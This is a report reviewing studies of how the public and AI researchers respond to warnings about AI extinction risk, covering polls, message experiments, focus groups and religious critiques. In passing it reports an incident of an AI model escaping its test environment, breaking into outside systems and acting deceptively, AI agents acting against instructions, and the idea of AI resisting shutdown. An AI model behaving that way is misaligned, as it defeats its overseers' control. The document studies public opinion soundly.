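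A simpler explanation is that many people think extinction by AI is unlikely. They have good reason to find a message about jobs more compelling, whether or not they fear death or are bad at mathematics.

### Fear and hope

Campaigners who warn of extinction can use a frightening or a hopeful tone. A master's student at the University of Oxford compared the two in an experiment with 1,200 Americans. Three groups each read a different article explaining that AI was advancing quickly and could cause a catastrophe if people misused it or it got out of control. One article described only the dangers, another emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and a third began with fear and moved to hope. A control group read no article.

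| Outcome | Article with the largest effect | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk of extinction | Fear | The mixed article came second and the hopeful one third |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | Hope | All three beat the control group, but did not differ significantly from one another |
| Support for a six-month pause in some AI development | Fear | Feeling hopeful went with less support |
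| Intention to read or talk about AI risks | Fear and hope | Both effects were small |

The fear article's effect was clearest at the extremes of the scale. In that group, 9% rated the risk of extinction as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group, though most readers still chose a lower rating. The share who rated the risk as extremely low was only a third of the control group's.

Readers found the fear article less credible than the others, which weakened its effect on perceived risk. The hopeful article made regulation seem more likely to work. This may be why it did so well at raising support for a regulator, although people who felt more afraid also supported regulation more. Frightened people who see no remedy have little reason to support a new agency. Hearing that researchers are making good progress, however, may make a pause seem less necessary.

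The student wrote the articles herself, with only one for each tone, so readers may have responded to differences other than fear and hope. She also acknowledged testing too many things without firm hypotheses. Her finding that fear raises perceived risk is fairly convincing. The advantage of hope for regulation could easily be due to chance, so it is a poor basis for choosing a campaign slogan.

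### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics worry that extinction warnings could make people stop caring about harms such as biased algorithms and fake videos, which would benefit the companies responsible. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three preregistered experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people, most of them American and 1,500 British.

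Depending on their group, participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about catastrophic risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ between groups in topic but not in style.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. These shifts are modest, about 6% or 7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the shift was only 0.31 points and was not significant after a correction for the number of tests.

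The table shows what the same headlines did to ratings of immediate risks. If the critics are right, the changes should be negative.

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under .01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | .22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | .56 |
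| Likelihood within ten years | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | .37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | .71 |
| Impact if they happened | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | .051 |
| Impact if they happened | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | .67 |

Six of the seven changes are positive. The only negative one narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people dismiss present harms, at least in the first few minutes afterward.

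Participants in every group thought immediate risks more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since human extinction would do more damage than misinformation. Some may have given extinction a lower impact rating because they found it hard to believe, even though they were asked to suppose that it had happened.

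The critics' strongest argument is about institutions. A person can rate one risk higher without rating another lower, but a legislature with time for only one AI bill has to choose, and so does a newspaper with one front page. Gilardi concludes in a University of Zurich statement that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'". His experiments show that ordinary readers can keep both kinds of risk in mind, but they don't test whether politicians will act on both.

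Warnings of everyday harm might also distract people from threats to human existence. In the FrameWorks Institute's small focus groups, examples of injustice turned the discussion away from those threats, but this doesn't show that participants worried less about them.

### Company leaders and a real incident

The research firm Engagious tested messages that combined everyday harms with catastrophe, and reported the results in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026). It held two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Participants turned a dial as they listened, so that researchers could see which sentences they liked.

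In July, Engagious tested a message that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, Engagious replaced the leaders' warnings with an account of a recent incident in which an AI model escaped from its test environment, broke into outside systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

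Engagious credits the incident, but it had also changed other parts of the script. For the August version, it added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have pre-empted that objection from sceptics. Participants responded by naming films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI is "making people dumber" with one that it is "dehumanizing". Any of these changes could have made the script more persuasive, and so could differences between the two sets of participants. To isolate the effect of the incident, researchers would have to assign people at random to scripts that differed only in that passage.

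The claim that AI is dehumanizing did much better than the earlier claim that AI makes people dumber. It did slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. People who used AI didn't believe it was making them dumber, and they may have felt insulted by the suggestion. Calling AI dehumanizing puts the blame on the technology instead. The claim is close to Pope Leo's argument from human dignity, but nobody mentioned God in Engagious' account of the message, and listeners may simply have thought of automated customer service.

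The script that Engagious recommends uses both kinds of warning, with everyday harm first. It starts with jobs, children, privacy and other present problems, then describes the incident, moves on to possible catastrophes and ends with specific laws, such as a requirement that companies be able to switch off an AI system in a crisis. Present harms give the speaker credibility, and the incident connects those harms to something much worse. Engagious did not test this order against any other, so its advantage is plausible but unproven.

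Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy, so they accepted the specific laws more readily than "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of those men supported a binding international agreement. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that the government would enforce them badly.

### An evening with someone who expects the worst

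Short messages leave little room to argue that AI could cause human extinction, but on 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had about an hour to make that case at Harvard University. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 and then took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report whether the audience's opinions changed.

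About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. They estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, assuming companies went largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% bracket to 60–80%.

The median overstates the change because it can jump by a whole bracket when only a few people near the middle change their answers. The average rose by about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same bracket both times, 29 raised their estimates and six lowered them.

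Newcomers' estimates changed most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

People who choose to attend a talk arguing that AI will kill everyone are not typical of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% of his audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The study had no control group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even in an anonymous survey. Soares was also one of the two researchers. The result shows that an hour of argument can persuade some interested newcomers, but not how it would affect people who did not attend.

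Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, got a more dramatic result from 100 Americans, 20 of them his own friends and relatives. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four texts on catastrophic risk, and 79% then said they had become more concerned. But he asked people how much the text had changed their minds, which encourages polite answers, instead of measuring their views before and after. The four texts did not differ significantly in effect, though a story about humans gradually losing control had the highest average.

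### Worry, policy support and action

These studies measured different things, so their results can both be correct even though they seem to disagree about whether extinction warnings work. Suppose a woman rates her worry about jobs at 8 out of 10 and her worry about extinction at 3. A message about jobs raises her worry about jobs to 8.2, and a message about extinction raises her worry about extinction to 4. In an experiment like Hoes and Gilardi's, the extinction message would have the larger effect, but in a survey like that of Trippenbach and colleagues, she would still pick the jobs message as more compelling.

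People can also believe in a danger without treating it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June 2026. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too harsh, since a person who can't pay her rent may put the cost of living first and still care about extinction. But convincing her of the danger would not be enough to win her vote.

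People can also support laws that would reduce the risk of extinction even when a message fails to make them fear it. In the first round of Engagious' focus groups, participants supported six AI policies, including government safety tests and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

### After September 2026

Public attention to extinction rose sharply in September 2026, after warnings from people in the industry and news of AI agents acting against instructions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These figures can't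 be compared with Jain's 27% to show a trend, because people can be somewhat concerned about an event without thinking it likely.

The surge in public concern about existential risk has made part of Trippenbach and colleagues' 2025 argument out of date. They saw no strong evidence that this concern was growing, although YouGov (2025) had found an increase since March of that year. The polls of September 2026 leave little doubt that existential risk now worries most Americans.

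The 2025 survey's ranking of themes, with jobs first and existential risk last, may also be out of date. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. But participants in the newer poll could call every goal important, whereas those in the 2025 survey had to choose, and "human control" is a milder phrase than "extinction". Someone would have to repeat the 2025 survey to find out whether the order has changed.

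One of its results does seem to have lasted. In 2025, messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% of respondents were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. Campaigners who want to warn of mass death may still do better to warn about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

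The surge is also a rough test of the distraction hypothesis. In the same poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. Months of news about rogue AI don't seem to have made people less worried about AI's everyday effects.

The cause of the surge is harder to identify because insiders' warnings reached the public at about the same time as news of real incidents, and the polls can't separate their effects any better than Engagious could. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. This resembles the July focus groups, where company leaders' warnings persuaded liberals but not conservatives. President Trump's dismissal of the fears as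 a hoax may have mattered as much as who gave the warnings.

The partisan gap is a smaller obstacle for some policies than for others. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development, so many people who don't fear extinction must support them too. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. In the Oxford student's experiment, the frightening article raised support for a pause the most, so campaigners for a pause may have to talk about extinction.

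## Why might AI researchers respond differently from the public?

Campaigners who want AI companies to slow down need to persuade some of the companies' employees as well as voters. AI specialists are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public, but this doesn't show that they respond differently to moral or religious warnings. Two people can start with different opinions and change them by the same amount after reading the same text. Several surveys have compared the two groups' opinions, but very few studies have tested how specialists respond to a message.

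### How far apart are the two groups?

The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared American adults with AI experts. Fifty-six percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but only 17% of the public did, according to *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025). Fifty-one percent of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI. Yet both groups wanted more personal control over AI and worried about bias, misinformation and too little regulation.

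An earlier survey also found disagreement about AI but agreement about regulating it. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2021 survey of 3,524 American adults and 425 students who were finishing a graduate course in AI. The students were taking online master's degrees at Georgia Tech. Most had jobs in computing, but only 11.8% worked directly in AI, so their answers are better evidence about technology workers in general than about AI researchers.

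| Statement (five-point scale) | Students' average compared with the public's |
|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 1.04 points higher |
| AI will benefit society | 0.82 points higher |
| I support the use of AI | 1.17 points higher |
| AI should be carefully managed | 0.28 points higher |
| The government should regulate AI | No significant difference (0.02 points) |

The students' answers also depended more than the public's on what the AI was for. Before rating each of six uses, participants read two sentences describing a benefit and a worry. The students overwhelmingly supported AI in self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and the automation of work, while the public was divided on these uses. Both groups were wary of autonomous weapons and of predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime is likely. The students were much more likely than the public to want the government to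 regulate those two uses.

Differences in demographics and attitudes, rather than technical knowledge, may explain why the students supported AI more than the public did. Eighty-one percent of the students were men, compared with 49% of the public sample, and the students were also younger, richer, less suspicious of technology and less averse to risk. Within the public sample, support for AI was higher among men, younger people and people with higher incomes.

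In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed a group much closer to the people who develop AI. In May 2024 they asked 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, and 825 American adults, about AI with subjective experience, meaning AI that could perceive and feel things from its own point of view. The table shows how many agreed with statements about such systems.

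| Statement about AI with subjective experience | Public | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should never build it | 41% | 17% |
| Governments should ban it | 31% | 15% |
| Governments should regulate it now | 66% | 41% |
| Governments should never regulate it | 13% | 11% |
| Developers should put safeguards in place now | 85% | 68% |
| It would be more dangerous to humanity than other AI | 59% | 46% |

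The gap on immediate regulation is about 0.7 standard deviations, so the average member of the public favoured it more than roughly three-quarters of the researchers did. The other two surveys found much more agreement about regulation, most likely because the subject was different. People can support rules for existing products and still think it too early to regulate machines with feelings, which most people in both groups thought unlikely to exist yet. Few researchers wanted to rule out regulation permanently.

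### Religious researchers and the religious public

The AI researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey were much less religious than the public. On a seven-point scale, 61% of researchers chose the lowest level of religiosity, compared with 33% of the public. About 6% of researchers and a quarter of the public chose one of the two highest levels.

More religious members of the public were more likely to support immediate regulation of AI with subjective experience and a ban, while more religious researchers were more likely to say that governments should encourage the development and deployment of such AI.

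The result for researchers could easily be a coincidence. Dreksler and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory, and they tested 14 statements about governance and risk. If the tests were independent and religiosity made no difference to researchers' answers, there would still be about an even chance of at least one result being significant at the usual threshold. Each participant also saw only half of the statements, so if religious researchers were spread evenly, only about 17 of the 265 who answered the question about encouraging development had chosen one of the two highest levels of religiosity.

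If the difference is real, one plausible explanation is geography. Everyone in the public sample lived in the United States, while about half of the researchers were originally from Asia and only 15% from North America. The analysis controlled for age, gender, politics and use of AI, but not for country or religion. A devout Hindu in Bangalore and a devout Baptist in Texas could choose the same number on the scale despite having learned very different things about what humans are permitted to create.

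Career choice may also explain the difference. A religious student who thinks that building minds is playing God will probably not train as an AI researcher. The religious people who enter the field may be mostly those who see no conflict between their faith and the work, or who see the work as a use of God-given talents. A preacher addressing them could not assume that they share the worries of an ordinary congregation.

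### Which warnings do researchers like?

In the first small study of messages, *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022), Gates and Burns had about 28 machine-learning researchers read or watch eight introductions to AI safety. They picked the participants at random from researchers with papers at three leading conferences. The participants rated how much they liked and agreed with each introduction and how informative it was.

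Jacob Steinhardt's essays *More Is Different for AI* came first on all three measures. A talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about existential risk from power-seeking AI came last or joint last on all three. In their comments, researchers asked for empirical evidence and said they wanted to hear from other AI researchers. They disliked philosophical approaches, speculation, and an emphasis on existential risk or on fears.

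The ratings don't show which of these features mattered. Steinhardt is a machine-learning researcher and Carlsmith is not, so part of the difference may come from who wrote the texts. One reader of the study noticed that some of the better-liked texts were less direct about extinction. But a talk by Gates that dealt with existential risk at length came second overall, perhaps because it reported what other researchers thought. All the participants went through the introductions in the same order, and what comes before a text can affect how good it seems. Gates and Burns measured whether people liked the material, not whether it changed their minds.

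Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did test for changes of mind. The survey had 111 participants, most of them academic researchers, with smaller numbers from industry and AI safety. They rated nine statements about AI, read one of four texts and then rated the statements again. Field assigned the texts at random:

- an essay by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, about the difficulty of giving machines the right goals
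- Bill Joy's "Why the future doesn't need us", which focuses on other technologies
- a vivid account of AI's near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *Wired* article about preventing misuse of AI, which did not mention human extinction and served as the baseline

Readers liked Russell's essay best. All the changes in opinion were small, and the texts did not differ significantly in their effects.

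Field suggests that specialists have settled world views and resist changing them, but the data are too weak to show this. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text, and a simple comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of at least about 0.85 standard deviations. Most of the moral and practical messages about surveillance and hiring algorithms had smaller effects than that on the general public, so the study could have missed similar effects on specialists.

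Joy's essay, which compares new technologies to Pandora's boxes, is the closest either study came to a mythic frame. No published experiment appears to have given AI researchers the same warning in practical, moral and religious versions. One obstacle is recruitment, since only 6% of the researchers who received Dreksler and colleagues' invitation took part, despite a reward worth $50. At that rate, an experiment with three groups of 500 would need about 24,000 invitations.

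### Five possible explanations

Without such an experiment, the reasons why researchers might respond differently remain hypotheses. Each of these five makes a prediction that somebody could test.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Researchers know how AI works and find the images inaccurate | They reject a demon with wicked intentions but accept the story of a wish granted too literally |
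| Their opinions rest on technical grounds | Practical arguments move them more than moral ones, except when they already see the issue as moral |
| Their profession discourages moral language | They think less of a colleague who uses it, and use it less in public than in private |
| Blame threatens their identity or income | They resist messages that accuse developers, especially if they earn their living from the product |
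| They are less religious | They respond to religious messages in the same way as non-religious members of the public |

More than one explanation may be true. An engineer could think it inaccurate to compare AI to a demon and also resent being compared to a sorcerer.

### Images that don't fit the machine

Some of Field's participants objected to inaccurate stories. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one named the idea that AI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans "like many movies". Another complained that the assigned reading contained no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". But participants were just as critical of arguments that used graphs. Two criticised their reading for assuming that a past trend would continue, and one compared it to Ray Kurzweil's books. This supports the first explanation, because people who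 care about accuracy should object to a bad extrapolation as much as to a bad metaphor.

Researchers also seem less inclined to assume that a capable machine must have a mind. Dreksler and colleagues asked which jobs an AI would need subjective experience to do as well as a skilled human.

| Task | Public: requires subjective experience | AI researchers: requires it |
|---|---|---|
| Serve as a therapist | 68% | 43% |
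| Act as a fair judge | 61% | 33% |
| Write a complex book | 56% | 34% |
| Develop a scientific theory | 31% | 25% |

Someone who thinks that only a being with feelings could write a complex book may find it natural to picture an AI author as a spirit of some kind, while a researcher who thinks no feelings are needed has less reason to. That researcher may still think machine minds are possible. The median estimate of the chance that AI will never have subjective experience was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. About a quarter of researchers and half of the public thought that AI would never have emotions.

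Specialists disagree about what future AI systems will be like, so technical training doesn't settle which images of AI are accurate. In Field's survey, 37% agreed that future systems will be tools without goals, while 51% thought that sufficiently advanced ones would develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Many in the second group would think it fair to compare AI to a golem that nobody can switch off, while many in the first would find the comparison silly.

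Some researchers may also reject an image because they have never encountered the argument behind it. Sixty-three percent of participants had never heard of, or knew only the name of, "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (r = −.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worry may also lead to familiarity, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field recruited most of the safety researchers from an AI safety fellowship, which would strengthen the correlation.

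In one discussion on an AI safety forum, technically minded people considered a religious reaction to AI. A contributor had told an older relative that Anthropic wanted its AI to build a smarter AI, which would build a smarter one still. The relative had no particular theory about the machine getting out of control, but he was disgusted because the project seemed to him demonic and like playing God.

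One forum contributor replied that playing God is good if you are good at it, citing the eradication of smallpox, vaccines and clean water. Another objected that everyone who plays God says the same, and that work on AI safety starts from the fact that people can't foresee what their creations will do. A third said that *Frankenstein* and the technical term "misalignment" describe much the same danger. These contributors aren't a sample of AI researchers, but they treated "playing God" as a claim to be judged by past results. The first contributor's examples fit Waytz and Young's experiment, in which people who remembered examples of playing God became more tolerant of it.

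### Technical opinions and professional norms

The second explanation is that researchers' opinions of AI may rest less on moral conviction than the public's. Luttrell and colleagues found that practical messages work better on people whose opinion doesn't rest on moral concerns, and the researchers in Gates and Burns's study preferred technical texts. However, none of the eight introductions they could choose from was a moral appeal, and none of these surveys measured how far researchers' opinions of AI rest on moral conviction.

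Interviews suggest that researchers and other AI professionals vary a great deal in how relevant they consider ethics to their work. Some of the people Anthis and colleagues interviewed treated it as irrelevant. One said that AI is just a collection of methods, which a government can use to track dissidents and a biologist can use to count whales. Another said his ethics were already "covered" and he saw no reason to go on discussing them. A third thought that an unethical model would be hard to sell, so he saw no conflict between doing right and making money. He might well listen to a practical argument for a moral conclusion, such as the claim that customers will abandon a biased product.

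Professional norms could produce the same answers. Scientists learn to state their evidence and avoid exaggeration, and they may see a colleague's moral appeal as an attempt to win without evidence. One of Anthis and colleagues' interviewees said he would "switch off completely" when he heard "catastrophic" or similarly big words. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* also suggests that many machine-learning researchers don't treat extinction as a possible outcome, because they are cautious about predictions that go beyond the evidence. It distinguishes this from caution in making decisions, with an example from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Many people, including epidemiologists, said there was too little evidence that masks worked, and did not suggest wearing them anyway. They would probably have accepted that masks might help, so on this view their decisions were too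 cautious, even given their caution about predictions.

These complaints are about alarm and speculation, which are different from moral language. "This system could kill everyone" is a speculative claim with no moral language. "This system rejects qualified Black applicants, and that is unjust" is a moral claim about something an engineer can check with data. If the norm among researchers is against speculation, they should not object to the second claim, but if it is against moralizing, they should find the first more acceptable. None of the studies compared responses to these two kinds of claim.

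It is also unclear whether researchers are worried about what colleagues think. Field's participants complained about dramatic stories in a survey that collected no personal information, so their reputations were not at stake. They may have absorbed the norm against such stories so thoroughly that they apply it in private, or they may just dislike that kind of writing. Testing whether moral language lowers specialists' respect for a researcher would require showing them two versions of the same talk, one with moral language and one without, and asking how competent the speaker seemed.

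### Blame and livelihood

Anyone who tells AI researchers that AI developers are endangering humanity is accusing many of them. They may reject the claim because accepting it would mean thinking worse of themselves or giving up a good salary. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues looked for signs of it in their survey.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found mixed evidence that professional interests explain the students' views. The students were more likely than the public to think that self-driving cars and automating work would benefit society, and both offer large commercial opportunities. But they were slightly less likely to think so about recommendation systems, such as those that choose what people see on social media (a difference of 0.16 points, p = .020). Technology companies make a lot of money from these systems, so students who were defending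 their industry should have rated them highly. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that the students' backgrounds and values may matter more than their professional interests. A stronger test would look at people who work on the product in question, because a programmer at a bank, for example, loses nothing by criticising social media.

Field's results don't settle the matter either. On a five-point scale, participants from industry agreed slightly more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated (3.57 versus 3.27). But they agreed less that safety work slows progress and wastes time (1.86 versus 2.29), which is the opposite of what you would expect from self-interest. Only about one participant in six came from industry, so neither difference is reliable.

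The interviews show more directly how people deal with blame. Anthis and colleagues' interviewees mostly attributed biased results to the data. They consistently said that other people or institutions should resolve conflicts between goals such as fairness and accuracy. One described current systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits" that nobody understood or answered for as a whole.

An engineer who rejects blame for AI risk may be avoiding guilt, but she may also be right. A large AI system depends on thousands of people, and an engineer who adjusts one part of it may have little influence over its use. These explanations predict different responses when a critic identifies the decision she made and the harm it did. If she is avoiding guilt, she should resist even more, but if she objected because the blame was too vague, she should find the specific accusation fairer.

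Some interviewees accepted responsibility even when it went against their interests. One developer said he and his colleagues could not "blindly close our eyes" and blame the data. Another had blocked a government contract for his own company because he thought it was a very bad idea to let software decide which students received scholarships. These accounts are self-reported, and people who volunteer for an interview about AI may be more reflective than their colleagues. Still, the accounts show that a financial interest doesn't always decide what someone thinks is right.

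### Is it because fewer researchers are religious?

Researchers' low religiosity most plausibly explains a different response when a message cites scripture. Most of the researchers in Dreksler and colleagues' survey chose the lowest level of religiosity, and someone who doesn't believe in God has no reason to worry about offending him. The explanation is much less convincing for secular moral messages, since people without religion also have moral convictions. Waytz and Young found aversion to playing God at every level of religiosity, so even the phrase "playing God" may affect some secular researchers.

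Religiosity can't easily explain the whole difference in opinions either. A third of the public also chose the lowest level of religiosity. If religion were the main cause, these people should be about as relaxed as researchers about AI with subjective experience. Dreksler and colleagues' data could show whether they are, but the published analysis covers only how religiosity relates to opinion within each group.

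If religious researchers really are keener on developing such AI, making researchers as religious as the public would widen the gap between the groups, which is a further problem for the explanation. People's responses seem to depend on what their religion teaches about making things and whether they connect it with their work.

### Moral appeals among researchers

Technical audiences don't reject moral language as such. Seventy-seven percent of Field's participants agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a statement about professional duty. Only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. Some used strong moral language. One wrote that the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", and contrasted this with the idea of an evil AI destroying humanity. This participant evidently objected only to calling a machine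 evil.

Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) note in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of machine-learning researchers, that members of the profession have also acted against uses of AI they saw as unethical. The Georgia Tech students' support for regulating weapons and predictive policing fits this pattern. The description of predictive policing they read mentioned the claim that it increases arrests in minority neighbourhoods. The public read the same description, so the students were no less responsive to a moral concern in this case, though they may already have known about the problem.

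A commenter on *The inordinately slow spread of good AGI conversations in ML* argued that moral blame, such as being told she is part of a capitalist machine that hurts minorities, would persuade a typical Google engineer more than a technical argument about how a very intelligent system might escape human control. This is one person's impression, meant partly as a complaint, but it fits the other examples, in which researchers accept moral claims about people and companies and are more sceptical of stories about wicked machines.

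Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, made a moral appeal to his own profession in "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies" (October 2026). He addresses readers who already value safety and asks them to act on that value, much as moral reframing does. He is also a colleague, so he is hard to dismiss as someone who doesn't understand the technology. But he asks people to give up their jobs, and the fourth explanation predicts that they will resist this kind of request most.

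Counting resignations would be a poor way to judge whether Bengio's appeal worked. People leave companies for many reasons, and those who care most about safety may have already been planning to go. Others may agree with every moral premise but stay because they think they can do more good from inside. A survey that recorded only whether people left would count this second group as unmoved, although they disagree with Bengio only about what would work.

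## Does a resemblance to religion count against warnings about AI?

Many AI researchers dislike warnings that sound like films about demons or doomsday. Some critics say that even people who warn in sober technical language are retelling a religious story about the end of the world. If these critics are right, people who fear extinction by AI may deserve no more trust than the prophets who wrongly predicted the date the world would end.

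### The charge at its strongest

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) lists six steps that most stories about the end of the world share: the world is corrupt, a prophet gives a warning, people suffer, humanity comes close to destruction, a higher power intervenes, and a perfect world follows. In the AI version, the flaw is the human body and mind, and technology is supposed to free people from both. Machines take people's jobs and then threaten everyone's survival, until a few brilliant researchers learn to control them and create abundance. Thelot suspects that only people who can afford the technology would be saved. Since people have publicly predicted the end of the world more than 200 times, Thelot thinks AI warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

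Scholars of religion noticed the resemblance long before ChatGPT. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism: alienation from the world, a desire for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. He found all three in popular science books about robots and AI.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres apply a similar criticism to a group of movements. In 2023 they coined the acronym TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists, for example, want to use technology to overcome the limits of body and mind, and longtermists give great moral weight to the distant future. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, the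 ideas behind the race for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres calls the bundle a "secular religion" that promises immortality and a heaven "in the literal heavens".

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay by an undergraduate student of philosophy and religion on a forum for effective altruists, argues that predictions of an AI apocalypse parallel religious ones and that this should lower their credibility. The student was 95% confident of this but didn't know how much lower it should be. The essay criticizes the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at 10% for AI and about 0.1% for climate change.

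These critics treat three separate arguments as one, though each needs different evidence. They say that the idea behind warnings about AI comes from religion, that similar predictions have always failed, and that people believe the warnings because doing so meets an emotional need.

The resemblance is also weaker than it first appears. The stories in the first two columns of the table follow Geraci's account, and the third column summarises the usual warning.

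| | Ancient apocalypse | Salvation through AI | Extinction by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil powers make good people suffer | The body limits the mind and then dies | People are building something they may not be able to control |
| What brings the end | God's plan | The progress of technology | Developers who go ahead anyway |
| Can people prevent it? | No | No, and they should welcome it | Yes |
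| Who is saved | The faithful | People who upload their minds to machines | Nobody |
| What follows | A kingdom without evil | A virtual paradise | A world without people |

Thelot's six steps fit AI so well partly because they combine the views of two groups. The defective body and the digital paradise come from people who welcome superintelligence, and the threat to everyone's survival comes from people who fear it. Some people have belonged to both. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity was good and that people should help bring it about, and he now wants companies to stop building superintelligence.

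### Where an idea comes from

An idea's origin is not evidence for or against its truth. Georges Lemaître, who proposed an early version of the Big Bang theory, was a Catholic priest. Some physicists disliked his theory because it sounded like Genesis, but astronomers settled the matter through observation.

A critic who rejects the belief because of its origin would have to show that people hold it only because they inherited the story, and would keep holding it whatever the evidence. That could be true of someone who is sure that history must have an end and has picked AI as the cause. It is harder to show for the technical argument, in which a capable system pursues a slightly wrong goal and has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. A reader can check each of those steps, and may find that one is wrong, without any belief about where history is going.

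Geraci does not claim that a religious origin makes a prediction false. In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he says that the promises of writers like Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec matter because they shape public debate and funding, "whether or not they are plausible". He wants people to discuss the religious content openly.

The link to eugenics has the same limits. It is a good reason to check whether people who talk about improving humanity have kept the old prejudices about race and disability, but it isn't evidence about whether an AI system would escape human control. Torres does not use it as such, and agrees with the most pessimistic members of this "secular religion" that the technology threatens humanity, despite being one of its best-known critics. Torres told Religion News Service that even the best outcome of the race for artificial general intelligence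 is one in which humans are "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

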